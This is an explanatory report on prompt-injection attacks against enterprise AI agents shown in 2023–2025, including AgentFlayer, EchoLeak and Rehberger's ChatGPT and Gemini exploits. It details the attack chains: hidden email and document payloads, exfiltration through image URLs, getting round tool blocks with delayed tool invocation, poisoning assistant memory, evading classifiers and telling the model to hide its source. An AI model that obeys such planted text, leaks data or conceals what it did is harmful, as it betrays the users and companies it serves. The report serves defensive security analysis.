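# Zero-click hijacking of enterprise AI agents at Black Hat and DEF CON 2025

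## How text that an AI agent reads can take control of it

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out a task, for example to search files, send email or edit records. In August 2025 security researchers showed that an outsider could take control of several widely used workplace agents by planting instructions in emails, shared documents, support tickets and calendar invitations that the agents would read during normal work. The best-known set of these attacks, AgentFlayer, affected ChatGPT, agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the code editor Cursor, Salesforce Einstein (an assistant inside a customer database), Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

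The researchers worked for Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Zenity (2025) announced the attacks on August 6 at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas, where its co-founder Michael Bargury and the researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented them. Black Hat is a commercial security conference with research talks and vendors' booths. DEF CON, which follows it in the same city, is an older, cheaper and more informal gathering of hackers. Zenity benefits when companies worry about their agents, and at Black Hat a year later, Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million funding round. This commercial interest is a good reason to read its wording closely, especially the term "zero-click". There is less reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since OpenAI and Microsoft both paid bounties for the reports.

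### One stream of text

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A user types a request, and ordinary software passes it to the model. The model replies with either an answer or a call for a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "invoice". The software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop stops when the model replies with an answer.

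What the tools can reach depends on what the user has connected. ChatGPT's links to a user's outside accounts were called connectors in 2025 and are now called apps (OpenAI, *Apps*, 2025). Business users could connect Google Drive, Dropbox, OneDrive, Box and SharePoint from June 2025, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025). Many other products rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a developer puts a data source behind an MCP server, and AI applications that follow the standard can connect to it. A programmer can thus let a coding agent look up work tickets without writing special software.

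Each turn of the loop adds to the text the model reads. After a single search, that text may include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email, all joined into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an old weakness of databases. Attackers used to type commands in the database language SQL into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs them. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict each token from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process separates the user's request from a sentence in the stranger's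 email.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags matter inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open models, using identical web prose in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words, so style outweighed the tags. The classifiers' scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts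 to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted text was rated least like the user's words to 70% when it was rated most like them.

So a model can tell to some extent who is speaking, but an attacker can imitate the cues it relies on. Even so, models don't obey every instruction they read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models and planted web instructions, in which compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. An attack tailored to one agent and one task can succeed far more often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a planted email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests when the user asked for research into the day's emails. Although OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the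 model refuses, an attacker who can send a thousand emails can succeed even if most of them fail.

Models also don't reliably resist attacks they have detected. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The experiment covered 634 steps in which the model's internal state showed it had registered a planted instruction. In 47% of those steps, the model described the risk but took no defensive action.

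### The way in, the hijack and the way out

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that a model will later read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea. The planted instructions are the payload. (A user who types a trick prompt to get round a chatbot's own rules is doing something different, usually called jailbreaking.)

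Greshake and colleagues distinguished two ways to deliver an attack. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text on a web page or in a document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, most simply by email. Active delivery is convenient against companies because they publish addresses and forms so that strangers can write to them. The text can also be invisible to people. About 70% of the instructions that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* catalogues were in parts of a web page that a browser never displays.

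The attacker's instructions then control what the agent does with access it already has, so the attacker doesn't need a password or have to log in to the account. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. MacRumors reported OpenAI's assurance that, when using connectors, ChatGPT can open only documents it is authorised to view. This helps less than it might seem to, because a hijacked agent can follow that rule and still open everything the connected account can.

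The last part is either a way to send data to the attacker, which is called exfiltration, or an action that does harm by itself.

In a hypothetical case, a building firm gives its accounts clerk an AI assistant that can read the accounts mailbox, search the firm's shared files, edit the supplier list and send email. An attacker finds the mailbox address on the firm's website and sends in an ordinary-looking invoice as a PDF. Below the total, in white letters on a white page, the attacker has hidden a paragraph addressed to the assistant. It is written to look like part of the firm's procedure for handling invoices, and it includes a request to forward the current supplier contracts to an outside address for checking. The assistant can now read these instructions but has not yet acted on them.

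On Monday the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the new invoices. The assistant opens the mailbox and adds the PDF's text, including the white paragraph, to the model's input alongside the clerk's request. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next tool call is a search for supplier contracts. The software confirms that the clerk is allowed to see them and returns them. The assistant has now been hijacked, although no access control has failed. It then uses its email tool to send the contracts outside the firm. Finally it writes the summary, which may well be accurate, so the clerk has little reason to look further.

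### The lethal trifecta

Two months before the Las Vegas talks, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the three conditions that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The building firm's assistant meets all three because it can read the contracts, open incoming mail and send email. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. An assistant that cannot open incoming mail never reads the payload, one without access to the firm's files has no contracts to send, and one that cannot communicate outside the firm can find the contracts but not deliver them.

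The outward channel is hard to shut because it need not be an email tool. Any request to a web address can carry data, including the request that loads an image. The payload instructs the agent to display an image from the attacker's server and to write the stolen text into the image's address. When the image loads on the user's screen, the server receives the text. Willison found that vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the particular route. They cannot do this for combinations of tools that users put together themselves, and MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Willison's comment on Zenity's attack on Cursor, gives cutting off one of the three legs as the only defence. This is difficult because people connect an agent to their mail and files so that it can use both.

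Instead of a request for contracts, the invoice could contain a false notice that the firm's timber supplier has moved to a new bank, along with the attacker's account number. The assistant then edits the supplier list, and at the end of the month the firm pays the attacker in its normal payment run. No data leaves the firm, so a monitor that watched every outgoing message would find nothing. This attack doesn't require a way to send data out, because the change to the record itself does the harm. The attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can write to a record that people later rely on.

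Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed a broader version, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Its third condition is that the agent can "change state or communicate externally", where changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a customer record. Meta advises against letting an agent act unsupervised if it meets all three conditions in one session. The broader version fits the August 2025 attacks better, since the attack on Salesforce Einstein overwrote customers' contact details instead of copying them.

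### What the victim has to do

Zenity called most of its attacks "0click" but used the word loosely. In its press release, it claimed that all of them worked "without requiring any user action". Its web page, Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, defines 0click as "no user interaction" but then claims only that "in several scenarios" the user does not have to act. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the write-up that the researchers circulated in the week of the talks, uses a different test. It counts an attack as one-click if the user must take one ill-advised action, such as clicking a link, and as zero-click if the user can do nothing tangible to defend against it.

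That test is better because it defines a zero-click attack as one that needs no mistake by the victim. But the definition covers two quite different situations, and Zenity conflated them in its publicity.

In one, no person is involved, because some agents start work by themselves when a message arrives. If the building firm had set its assistant to process invoices on receipt, it could have sent out the contracts while the office was empty. The attack on a Copilot Studio agent that answered customers' emails was of this kind.

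In the other form, a person sets off the payload by making an ordinary request, as the clerk did. The attacks on Cursor and Einstein worked this way: the payload lay in a ticket or a support case until a developer or a sales representative asked the agent about it. The request is not something a training course would warn against. The attacker has to place the payload where a likely question will bring it up, and cannot choose when that happens.

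In a one-click attack, the attacker uses the hijacked agent to deceive its user. The agent answers an innocent question with a phishing link, or with the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the attack does harm only if the user clicks or pays. Zenity put its attacks on Gemini in this class, and those on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked the same way. A wary user can in principle refuse, but this is harder than refusing a stranger's email, because the bad advice comes from the assistant the user uses to make sense of their email.

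Security researchers who work on phones generally use "zero-click" more strictly, for attacks that don't require the victim to be using the phone. For instance, Google Messages automatically decodes incoming audio attachments to transcribe them, so an attacker can reach a flaw in an audio decoder without any user interaction (Google Project Zero, 2026). In early 2025, attackers put the spyware Graphite on the iPhones of two European journalists through a photo or video that the targets apparently did not have to open or view, according to Help Net Security's *iOS zero-click attacks used to deliver Graphite spyware (CVE-2025-43200)*. Among the attacks on agents, only those on agents that run unattended meet this standard. The attack on Cursor, for example, does not work unless the developer asks Cursor about the planted ticket. The phrase "little or no user interaction", used in The Decoder's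 *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, is therefore more accurate than Zenity's press release.

Hijacked agents also differ from hacked phones in how they can be repaired. Apple fixed the flaw behind the Graphite infections by correcting its software. An agent that follows a planted instruction is following instructions in text, as its makers built it to do, but for the wrong person. A vendor can block a known payload or a known route for data to leave, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI, in a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

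## Earlier demonstrations that supplied the techniques (2023 to June 2025)

Most of the techniques behind the August 2025 attacks were already public. Many came from the researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes on the blog Embrace The Red. The oldest date from spring 2023, when OpenAI was starting to connect ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services.

### Images and plugins

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. In early 2023, the user's browser would load any image in an answer from any server. Roman Samoilenko realised in late March that this let an attacker steal a conversation through an image's address. Samoilenko's attack used a single-pixel image and a web page that added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, as Willison (2023) explained in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. A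 visitor who pasted the text into ChatGPT also pasted the instructions.

Rehberger found the same leak a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on April 9. OpenAI replied that loading images was a feature and that it planned no changes, according to Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI began checking image addresses only in December.

The leak mattered more by then because OpenAI had introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services. Rehberger noticed that one plugin's output could trigger another when ChatGPT read a web page and text on the page caused it to search for flights with the Expedia plugin. The flight search was harmless, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with access to private data and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email.

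Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how a web page can steal a user's email through ChatGPT plugins. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page, which it does with a browsing plugin called WebPilot. The payload on the page tells ChatGPT to fetch the latest email through Zapier and summarise it in 20 words. ChatGPT then adds the summary to a URL on the attacker's server and has WebPilot open that URL, which sends the summary to the attacker. Because ChatGPT sometimes asked the user for confirmation, the payload also told it that it didn't need permission. In a May 2023 note, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of private data theft through ChatGPT plugins.

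Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm such actions while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to follow a confirmation link in the chat. The fix covered only Zapier's plugin, and Rehberger was still hoping for a general solution from OpenAI.

### Payloads that wait or persist

In November 2023 Rehberger found a more careful defence at Google. Gemini, then called Bard, could search a user's email and documents through a tool called the Workspace Extension. After reading untrusted content, it would not call that tool for the rest of the turn (one user message and the reply to it), but it could do so in the next turn.

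Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how to get past it. The attacker sends an email that tells Gemini what to do when the user next makes a request. In the demonstration, the instruction was to find a document about cats in the user's Drive and print it. When the user asks Gemini about the email and then asks something else, Gemini treats the search as part of the new request and runs it. Rehberger named this delayed tool invocation. At the time it did little damage by itself, because Google had already fixed the image leak and the document appeared only on its owner's screen. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

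A year later the trick still worked. In December 2024 Rehberger reported using it to write false entries into Gemini's long-term memory, a store of facts about the user that carries over between conversations. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows Gemini summarising a document about the physicist Albert Einstein and then asking whether the user would like to know more. If the user typed "yes", Gemini saved the attacker's "facts", among them that the user was 102 years old. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That is a fair description of the example, but less so of the technique. The team that hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations in August 2025 met the same kind of block and used delayed tool invocation to get round it, as SafeBreach (2026) acknowledges. (Zenity's "prompt mines", payloads left in a company's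 records until an employee's question brings them up, wait at an earlier stage, before the model has read them.)

ChatGPT's memory was easier to write to. In May 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that outside text could plant entries in it, and Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* tested three ways of doing so. An uploaded image and a Google Doc opened from a connected Drive both worked. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from web pages, so Rehberger had the page request a picture first and then the memory. This worked a few times, as did a delayed instruction. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

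Rehberger then combined the planted memory with the old image leak. OpenAI checked image addresses within the app itself, and the iPhone, Android and Mac versions lacked the check. A single visit to a malicious page could therefore plant an instruction to send every later message and reply to the attacker through an invisible image. ChatGPT would add that instruction to each new conversation. Rehberger reported the full chain in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped the image leak, but a website or document could still write memories, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

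### Microsoft 365 Copilot at Black Hat 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, searches a user's email, chats, calendar and files to answer questions. Bargury presented a talk on attacking it at Black Hat in August 2024, a year before AgentFlayer. The slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), already divided an attack into a way in, a hijack (labelled a "jailbreak") and a way to get data out or cause harm.

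Three of the six demonstrations assumed that the attacker had already broken into an employee's account, and some press coverage focused on these. In the other three, an outsider only had to send an email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation, and the victim did not have to open it, according to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). Copilot read Teams messages from strangers even if the user had not accepted them. The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask, but Microsoft made this easy by suggesting "summarize my email" as a first request.

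In one of these demonstrations, Copilot searched for sensitive data and leaked it through its choice of Bing searches, since it could query Bing but not open web pages. In another, an employee who asked for a supplier's bank details got the attacker's instead, with a citation to a genuine file. Zenity could do this because Copilot's search results reached the model as ordinary text, so an email that imitated a search result could influence both the answer and the source it cited. The third demonstration sent users to a phishing site.

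Bargury counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, according to Schwartz (2024) in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, and earlier that year Microsoft had released Prompt Shields, a tool for detecting planted instructions. Zenity wrote that none of these defenses caught the attack as of August 11, 2024, and that if Microsoft blocked its payload, finding another would take a few hours at most. Microsoft's head of AI incident response said the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems, according to Lazzaro (2024) in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*. Zenity also praised the cooperation, but complained that customers had to buy another Microsoft product to monitor what Copilot did.

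Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, also from August 2024, describes Rehberger's attack on the same assistant. An email made Copilot search for other messages, such as one with login codes, and hide their contents in a link using invisible Unicode characters. Microsoft closed the first report as low severity within a day, before Rehberger had shown the whole attack chain. By July the exploit had stopped working, and Copilot no longer seemed to display links. The attack needed the user to click the link because Microsoft had already fixed the image leak in Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, after an earlier report from Rehberger.

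### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up selling protection for AI systems, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. They called it EchoLeak and published it on June 11, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the steps of the attack from Aim's perspective.

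Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier, a model trained to spot planted instructions and keep them from Copilot. Aim worded the instructions in its email as if they were meant for the employee who received it, never mentioning Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect, and much legitimate office email does also tell people to do things.

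Copilot fetches only material that seems relevant to a user's question. Such search systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages closest to the question. A short email would match few questions, so Aim sent a very long one, expecting Copilot to split it into pieces. The email repeated the payload under headings on subjects employees ask about, such as leave of absence and the induction of new staff. Aim had also considered garbling the text with random characters. In a test with one of OpenAI's models for comparing meanings, this gave a passage numbers far from the original's, and Aim expected that a language model could still read the text. But Aim didn't know which search model Copilot used, and the headings were enough.

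When a user asked about one of these subjects, Copilot read the email along with the company's documents. The payload contained an instruction to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. That information could include the earlier conversation and any file or message Copilot had fetched. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company was directing how the model used data from inside it.

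Copilot removed external links and images from its answers before the user saw them. Its filter detected the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes right after the link's text, but missed another valid form that puts the address on a separate line. The user would still have had to click such a link, so Aim used an image instead.

The browser's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains. The attacker's server was not among them, so Aim searched those domains for a way to reach it. It found a SharePoint address that would fetch material from any server, but only for a user who had accepted the attacker's invitation to a site. It then found a Teams preview service that did the same without that condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, which received the stolen text as part of the address. The payload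 also instructed Copilot, on the pretext of compliance, never to mention the email, so the answer did not list it as a source.

The classifier failed because it misclassified text, and different wording might get past its successor. The browser enforced the image restriction exactly as Microsoft had written it, but the restriction allowed a domain that would forward requests to anyone.

Accounts differ on whether the victim had to do anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot picked up the payload while scanning emails in the background. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email sits in the mailbox until the user asks Copilot a question. Ravia is closer to the source, so EchoLeak is best understood as zero-click only in the looser sense.

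Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw, and that it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of problem. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), whereas the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high).

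Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that Microsoft now strips images and links in the overlooked format from incoming external content. They also include a table of defences that would have stopped the attack, and favour human approval and strict limits on image sources. The table is a reasoned guess, because they worked from public material and ran no experiments.

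### Who was first

Rehberger had taken email through ChatGPT two years before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral are wrong to call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used for concrete data theft in a production AI system. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or severely limited what the attacker could take. Rehberger's plugin attack fits that description, because the user had to send ChatGPT to the attacker's page. Zenity's 2024 Copilot attack fits less well, because the email arrived uninvited and the victim only asked for a summary.

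Zenity made a similar claim for its own work in August 2025. The company announced a "fundamental shift in the AI security landscape" in a press release, and Bargury called the ChatGPT attack the "first-ever" zero-click exploit against that chatbot, according to TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* (2025). The claim to have been first is better supported for some products than for others.

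The case for novelty is weakest for ChatGPT. A stranger's text had already made ChatGPT steal from a connected account in 2023, and a Google Doc had hijacked it in 2024. In Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury credited Rehberger with what was, as far as Bargury knew, the first attack of this general type. Zenity added a delivery method that let an attacker who knew only the victim's email address share a document into the victim's Drive, without luring anyone to a web page.

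The claim is strongest for Copilot Studio. Bargury showed in 2024 that companies could unwittingly use it to build agents that leak data. Zenity's 2025 attack on a customer-service agent did not depend on a person using the assistant, unlike all the attacks described above, including EchoLeak.

The attacks on Cursor and Salesforce Einstein applied known methods to new targets. Aim had already run malicious code on developers' machines through coding agents, Gruss told Goldman, although not necessarily through Cursor. The Einstein attack did a new kind of damage. Zenity's payload altered customer records that a whole company relied on, whereas Rehberger's false memories had altered what an assistant stored about one user.

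## An email that made a Copilot Studio agent send out customer records (February to July 2025)

One of the AgentFlayer attacks targeted an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents without programming, and worked while nobody was using the agent. An agent's builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, writes its instructions in plain English, uploads files for it to consult and picks the tools it can call. Zenity built an agent that sorted customers' emails, then emailed it as an outsider would. The agent sent back a company file and dozens of customer records.

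### The agent Zenity copied

In October 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that Copilot Studio agents would be able to start work in response to events "without human input". One example was an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey was developing with Microsoft to take on new clients faster. A pilot suggested that the agent could cut lead time by 90% and administrative work by 30%. In the same announcement, Microsoft listed a strategy against prompt injection among the product's protections.

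Microsoft also released a video of the agent, which Zenity used as its model. According to Zenity, McKinsey's agent monitors an inbox where clients send requests. When a request arrives, the agent looks up the client's earlier projects, picks a suitable consultant and emails them the request with the relevant background.

Zenity's simplified version passed each customer's request to the employee responsible for that customer. It ran whenever an email arrived in its inbox. It used a spreadsheet to look up which employee handled each account, one tool to fetch records from the customer database Salesforce, and another to send email. Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the Salesforce database was a test environment, so the attack exposed no real customers.

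The replica met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft because it read email from strangers, could open customer records and could send messages out. It needed the first two to do its job. It also needed to send email, but only to the company's own staff, whereas Zenity's tool could send it to anyone.

### Four emails

An outsider who finds such an inbox doesn't know what the agent behind it can do, so Zenity's first email instructed the agent to send the names of its knowledge sources (the files it consults) to the attacker's address. The agent replied with the name of the spreadsheet, "Customer Support Account Owners.csv".

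The second email was almost the same, but asked for tools instead of files. The agent listed the Salesforce tool and the email tool. It also listed UniversalSearchTool, which Zenity hadn't added. Copilot Studio agents use it internally to search their files.

With these names, the attacker could specify exactly what to fetch. In the third email, the attacker asked for the contents of the spreadsheet by name, and a few seconds later the agent sent the whole file, which had about 10 rows. Zenity put the limit at about 100 rows per email, but the replica's file was too small to demonstrate this.

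The fourth email told the agent how to use the Salesforce tool to fetch customer records and where to send them. The agent sent dozens of full records, as many as would fit in one email. Zenity overstated this as taking the "entire" customer database. An attacker would probably have to send many such emails, each for a different batch, to copy a large company's whole database.

This attack was easier to carry out than EchoLeak. Zenity didn't have to wait for an employee to ask a question, because its email reached the model as soon as it arrived. Nor did it have to get past a browser's restrictions, since the stolen data left through a tool that the maker had provided. The attacker also received the agent's replies and could use them to see what had worked and adjust the next email.

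### Why nobody had to be there

The attack depended on an event trigger, which starts an agent when something happens, such as an email arriving or a file being created. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger detects the event and sends the agent a message with the details and any instructions the maker has added for handling it. (Microsoft calls this message a "payload" too, but it is a normal part of the product.) The agent then decides which tools to call and calls them.

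An email trigger can therefore put a stranger's words and the maker's instructions into the same message. Zenity's emails showed that an attacker couldn't give the agent new tools, but could decide which of its existing tools it called, what it asked them for and where it sent the results. Microsoft's assurance to makers that agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions" therefore holds for which tools an agent has, but not for how it uses them.

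Permissions gave little protection either. When an employee chats with an agent, the agent can use that employee's login, so it can open only what the employee is allowed to see. When an incoming email starts the agent, there is no such employee. According to Microsoft's documentation, event triggers therefore run on the login of the person who made the agent. Any tool that needs a login must also use the maker's if the agent is to work unattended, because nobody is there to answer a password prompt.

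In effect, anyone who emailed the inbox could use the maker's access to Salesforce. Before makers publish such an agent, Microsoft reminds them that its users may be able to act with the maker's credentials. When an agent answers an open inbox, its users are everyone who has the address, though a maker could easily take "users" to mean colleagues.

In February 2026, Microsoft listed the use of makers' logins among ten common mistakes in setting up agents (Microsoft, 2026). It recommends using the end user's login instead, which is now the default for tools in Copilot Studio. This is sensible for an agent that people chat with, but it can't help when an agent has no end user. The maker of such an agent would have to restrict the account the agent uses, for example by letting it read only the fields needed to route a request.

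### Why the filters did not stop it

To explain the failure, Sharbat told the Black Hat audience that agents often have one filter on input and another on output, "but there's no filter between the LLM and its tools" (SC Media, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, 2025).

Microsoft's *Mission 06*, a training exercise for people who build agents, describes how Copilot Studio's content moderation checks users' messages and the agent's answers for offensive, unprofessional, threatening or otherwise harmful content. Microsoft notes that its main purpose is not to prevent security breaches. A polite email asking for a list of account owners contains no such content, and neither does a table of customers' details.

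Copilot Studio also scans incoming text for planted instructions, which Microsoft calls cross prompt injection attacks. This scan should have caught Zenity's emails. If it misses one, the agent calls tools it is allowed to use, and the customer records leave in the text that the model passes to the email tool. A filter that checks only the agent's answers to a user does not inspect that text.

### Disclosure and repair

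Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft opened a case a week later, confirmed the behaviour on March 13, and issued a fix and closed the case on April 24. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that it worked. On April 28 Microsoft awarded an $8,000 bounty and rated the flaw critical.

The rating supports Zenity's description of the attack as zero-click. On its severity scale for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection as "critical" when it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. The fix took 62 days, compared with five months for EchoLeak. But Microsoft had scheduled the general release of event triggers for March 24, according to a company notice that Ferreira reposted in *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. That was 11 days after Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and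 a month before the fix.

Zenity published its account of the theft of the records on July 7, a month before the Las Vegas talks. Mitchell reports that Zenity's emails no longer worked by then and that Microsoft confirmed this. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury gave the status as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", carefully making no claim about other emails.

Microsoft didn't tell Zenity how the fix worked. Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier for planted instructions. It also claimed that Microsoft had specifically blacklisted its payload, but this is harder to establish from outside, because a classifier that had learned to recognise similar emails would also stop the originals. Such a classifier would be harder to get round than a blacklist. Microsoft hasn't confirmed either explanation.

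Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent comment for administrators of Microsoft's office software, also gives a filter as the most likely explanation. But it relies on Zenity's account, so it isn't separate evidence.

Bargury told the Black Hat audience that an attacker could get past the fix by rewording the same instructions. Zenity makes the same argument in its write-up but doesn't show a reworded email that got through after April 24. The prediction was still reasonable, because Aim had already got past another Microsoft classifier by choosing its words carefully. Later tests by Pluto Security also fit the prediction. Pluto planted instructions in three other kinds of text that Copilot Studio agents read, including descriptions of MCP tools. The product detected instructions with explicit markers but missed instructions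 with the same intent when Pluto worded them like product copy. In November 2025, Capsule Security reported another Copilot Studio attack, ShareLeak, according to Claw Times (2026).

### A check before the tool runs

In September 2025 Microsoft began to offer a check where Sharbat had said there was none. Before the agent carries out its plan, Copilot Studio sends the plan, the user's prompt, the chat history and the inputs for each tool to a separate security system, which can approve or block the action. This system can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or one the customer has built.

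Zenity sells a product that does this for Copilot Studio and advertises that it can "intercept agent tool invocation in real time". Sharbat's diagnosis was therefore also an argument for buying that product. But Microsoft's decision to open the same point to inspection suggests that the diagnosis was right.

The check is optional, and Microsoft presents it as an extra for organisations whose security needs go beyond the built-in protections. If the security system doesn't respond within one second, the agent treats the action as approved and continues. Agents therefore keep working when the security system is slow or down, but without the check.

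In January, Microsoft (2026) illustrated the check with an example very similar to Zenity's. A finance agent handles every message sent to an invoice mailbox. It can update the customer database, email confirmations and consult a file of finance policies. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions telling the agent to search its files for unrelated sensitive information and email it out. Defender blocks the search before it runs, records the attempt and alerts the security team.

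The example illustrates how the check is supposed to work, but it isn't a test. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks Defender catches or how often it blocks legitimate work. Defender still has to judge whether a planned action looks malicious, but it has more information than a filter that checks only the incoming email, because it also checks which tool the agent is about to call and with what inputs. For example, searching the company's files is a strange response to an invoice, even if the email sounds innocent.

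A maker can also limit what the tools can do. In its February list, Microsoft warns against letting the model choose an email's recipient and content while it runs, and suggests that administrators restrict which email actions agents can use. Zenity advises makers to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. This suits an inbox for a few known suppliers better than one for customers, who may be writing for the first time.

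A rule that let the email tool write only to company addresses would have stopped all four replies from Zenity's replica, whatever the model output. The agent could still have done its job, which was only to alert the company's own employees. The same rule wouldn't work for Microsoft's finance agent, which has to send confirmations to whoever wrote in, including an attacker. The maker would have to restrict the content instead, for example by using a fixed confirmation text that the model can't change.

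Microsoft also recommends that a person approve risky actions. Copilot Studio has a setting that requires the end user's approval before an agent runs a tool, but Pluto Security found that it is off by default. Approval would probably have stopped Zenity's attack if the person had looked at the recipient's address. But requiring it would also have limited the agents' ability to work without anyone present, which Microsoft was advertising in October 2024.

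### McKinsey's own agent

Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent and never tested the original. This matters little for Copilot Studio itself, because the copy ran on Microsoft's actual service and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour before fixing it. Before April 24, other agents that combined an open inbox, access to private records and an unrestricted email tool were probably vulnerable to similar emails, although the wording needed might have varied with their instructions. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes the vulnerable group more broadly, as Copilot Studio agents that "engage with the Internet (including email)", and reports that Zenity found more than 3,500 agents online, though some of these may have had nothing worth stealing.

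Much less can be concluded about McKinsey's own agent. Zenity knew it from a short promotional video, which is weak evidence of the finished agent's security settings. McKinsey may have restricted who could write to the inbox, whom the agent could email or which records its login could open. In October 2024, Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* described McKinsey as still creating the agent, and the figures it quoted came from a pilot. Microsoft presented the agent as a tool for client onboarding, although Zenity and most of the later coverage called it a customer service agent.

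Zenity nevertheless wrote that McKinsey had configured its agent to respond to any email. Some press coverage further blurred the difference between McKinsey's agent and Zenity's copy. SC Media reported that both had access to Salesforce records. According to Zenity, McKinsey's agent was connected to various databases of customer information, and Zenity used Salesforce in their place when it built the copy.

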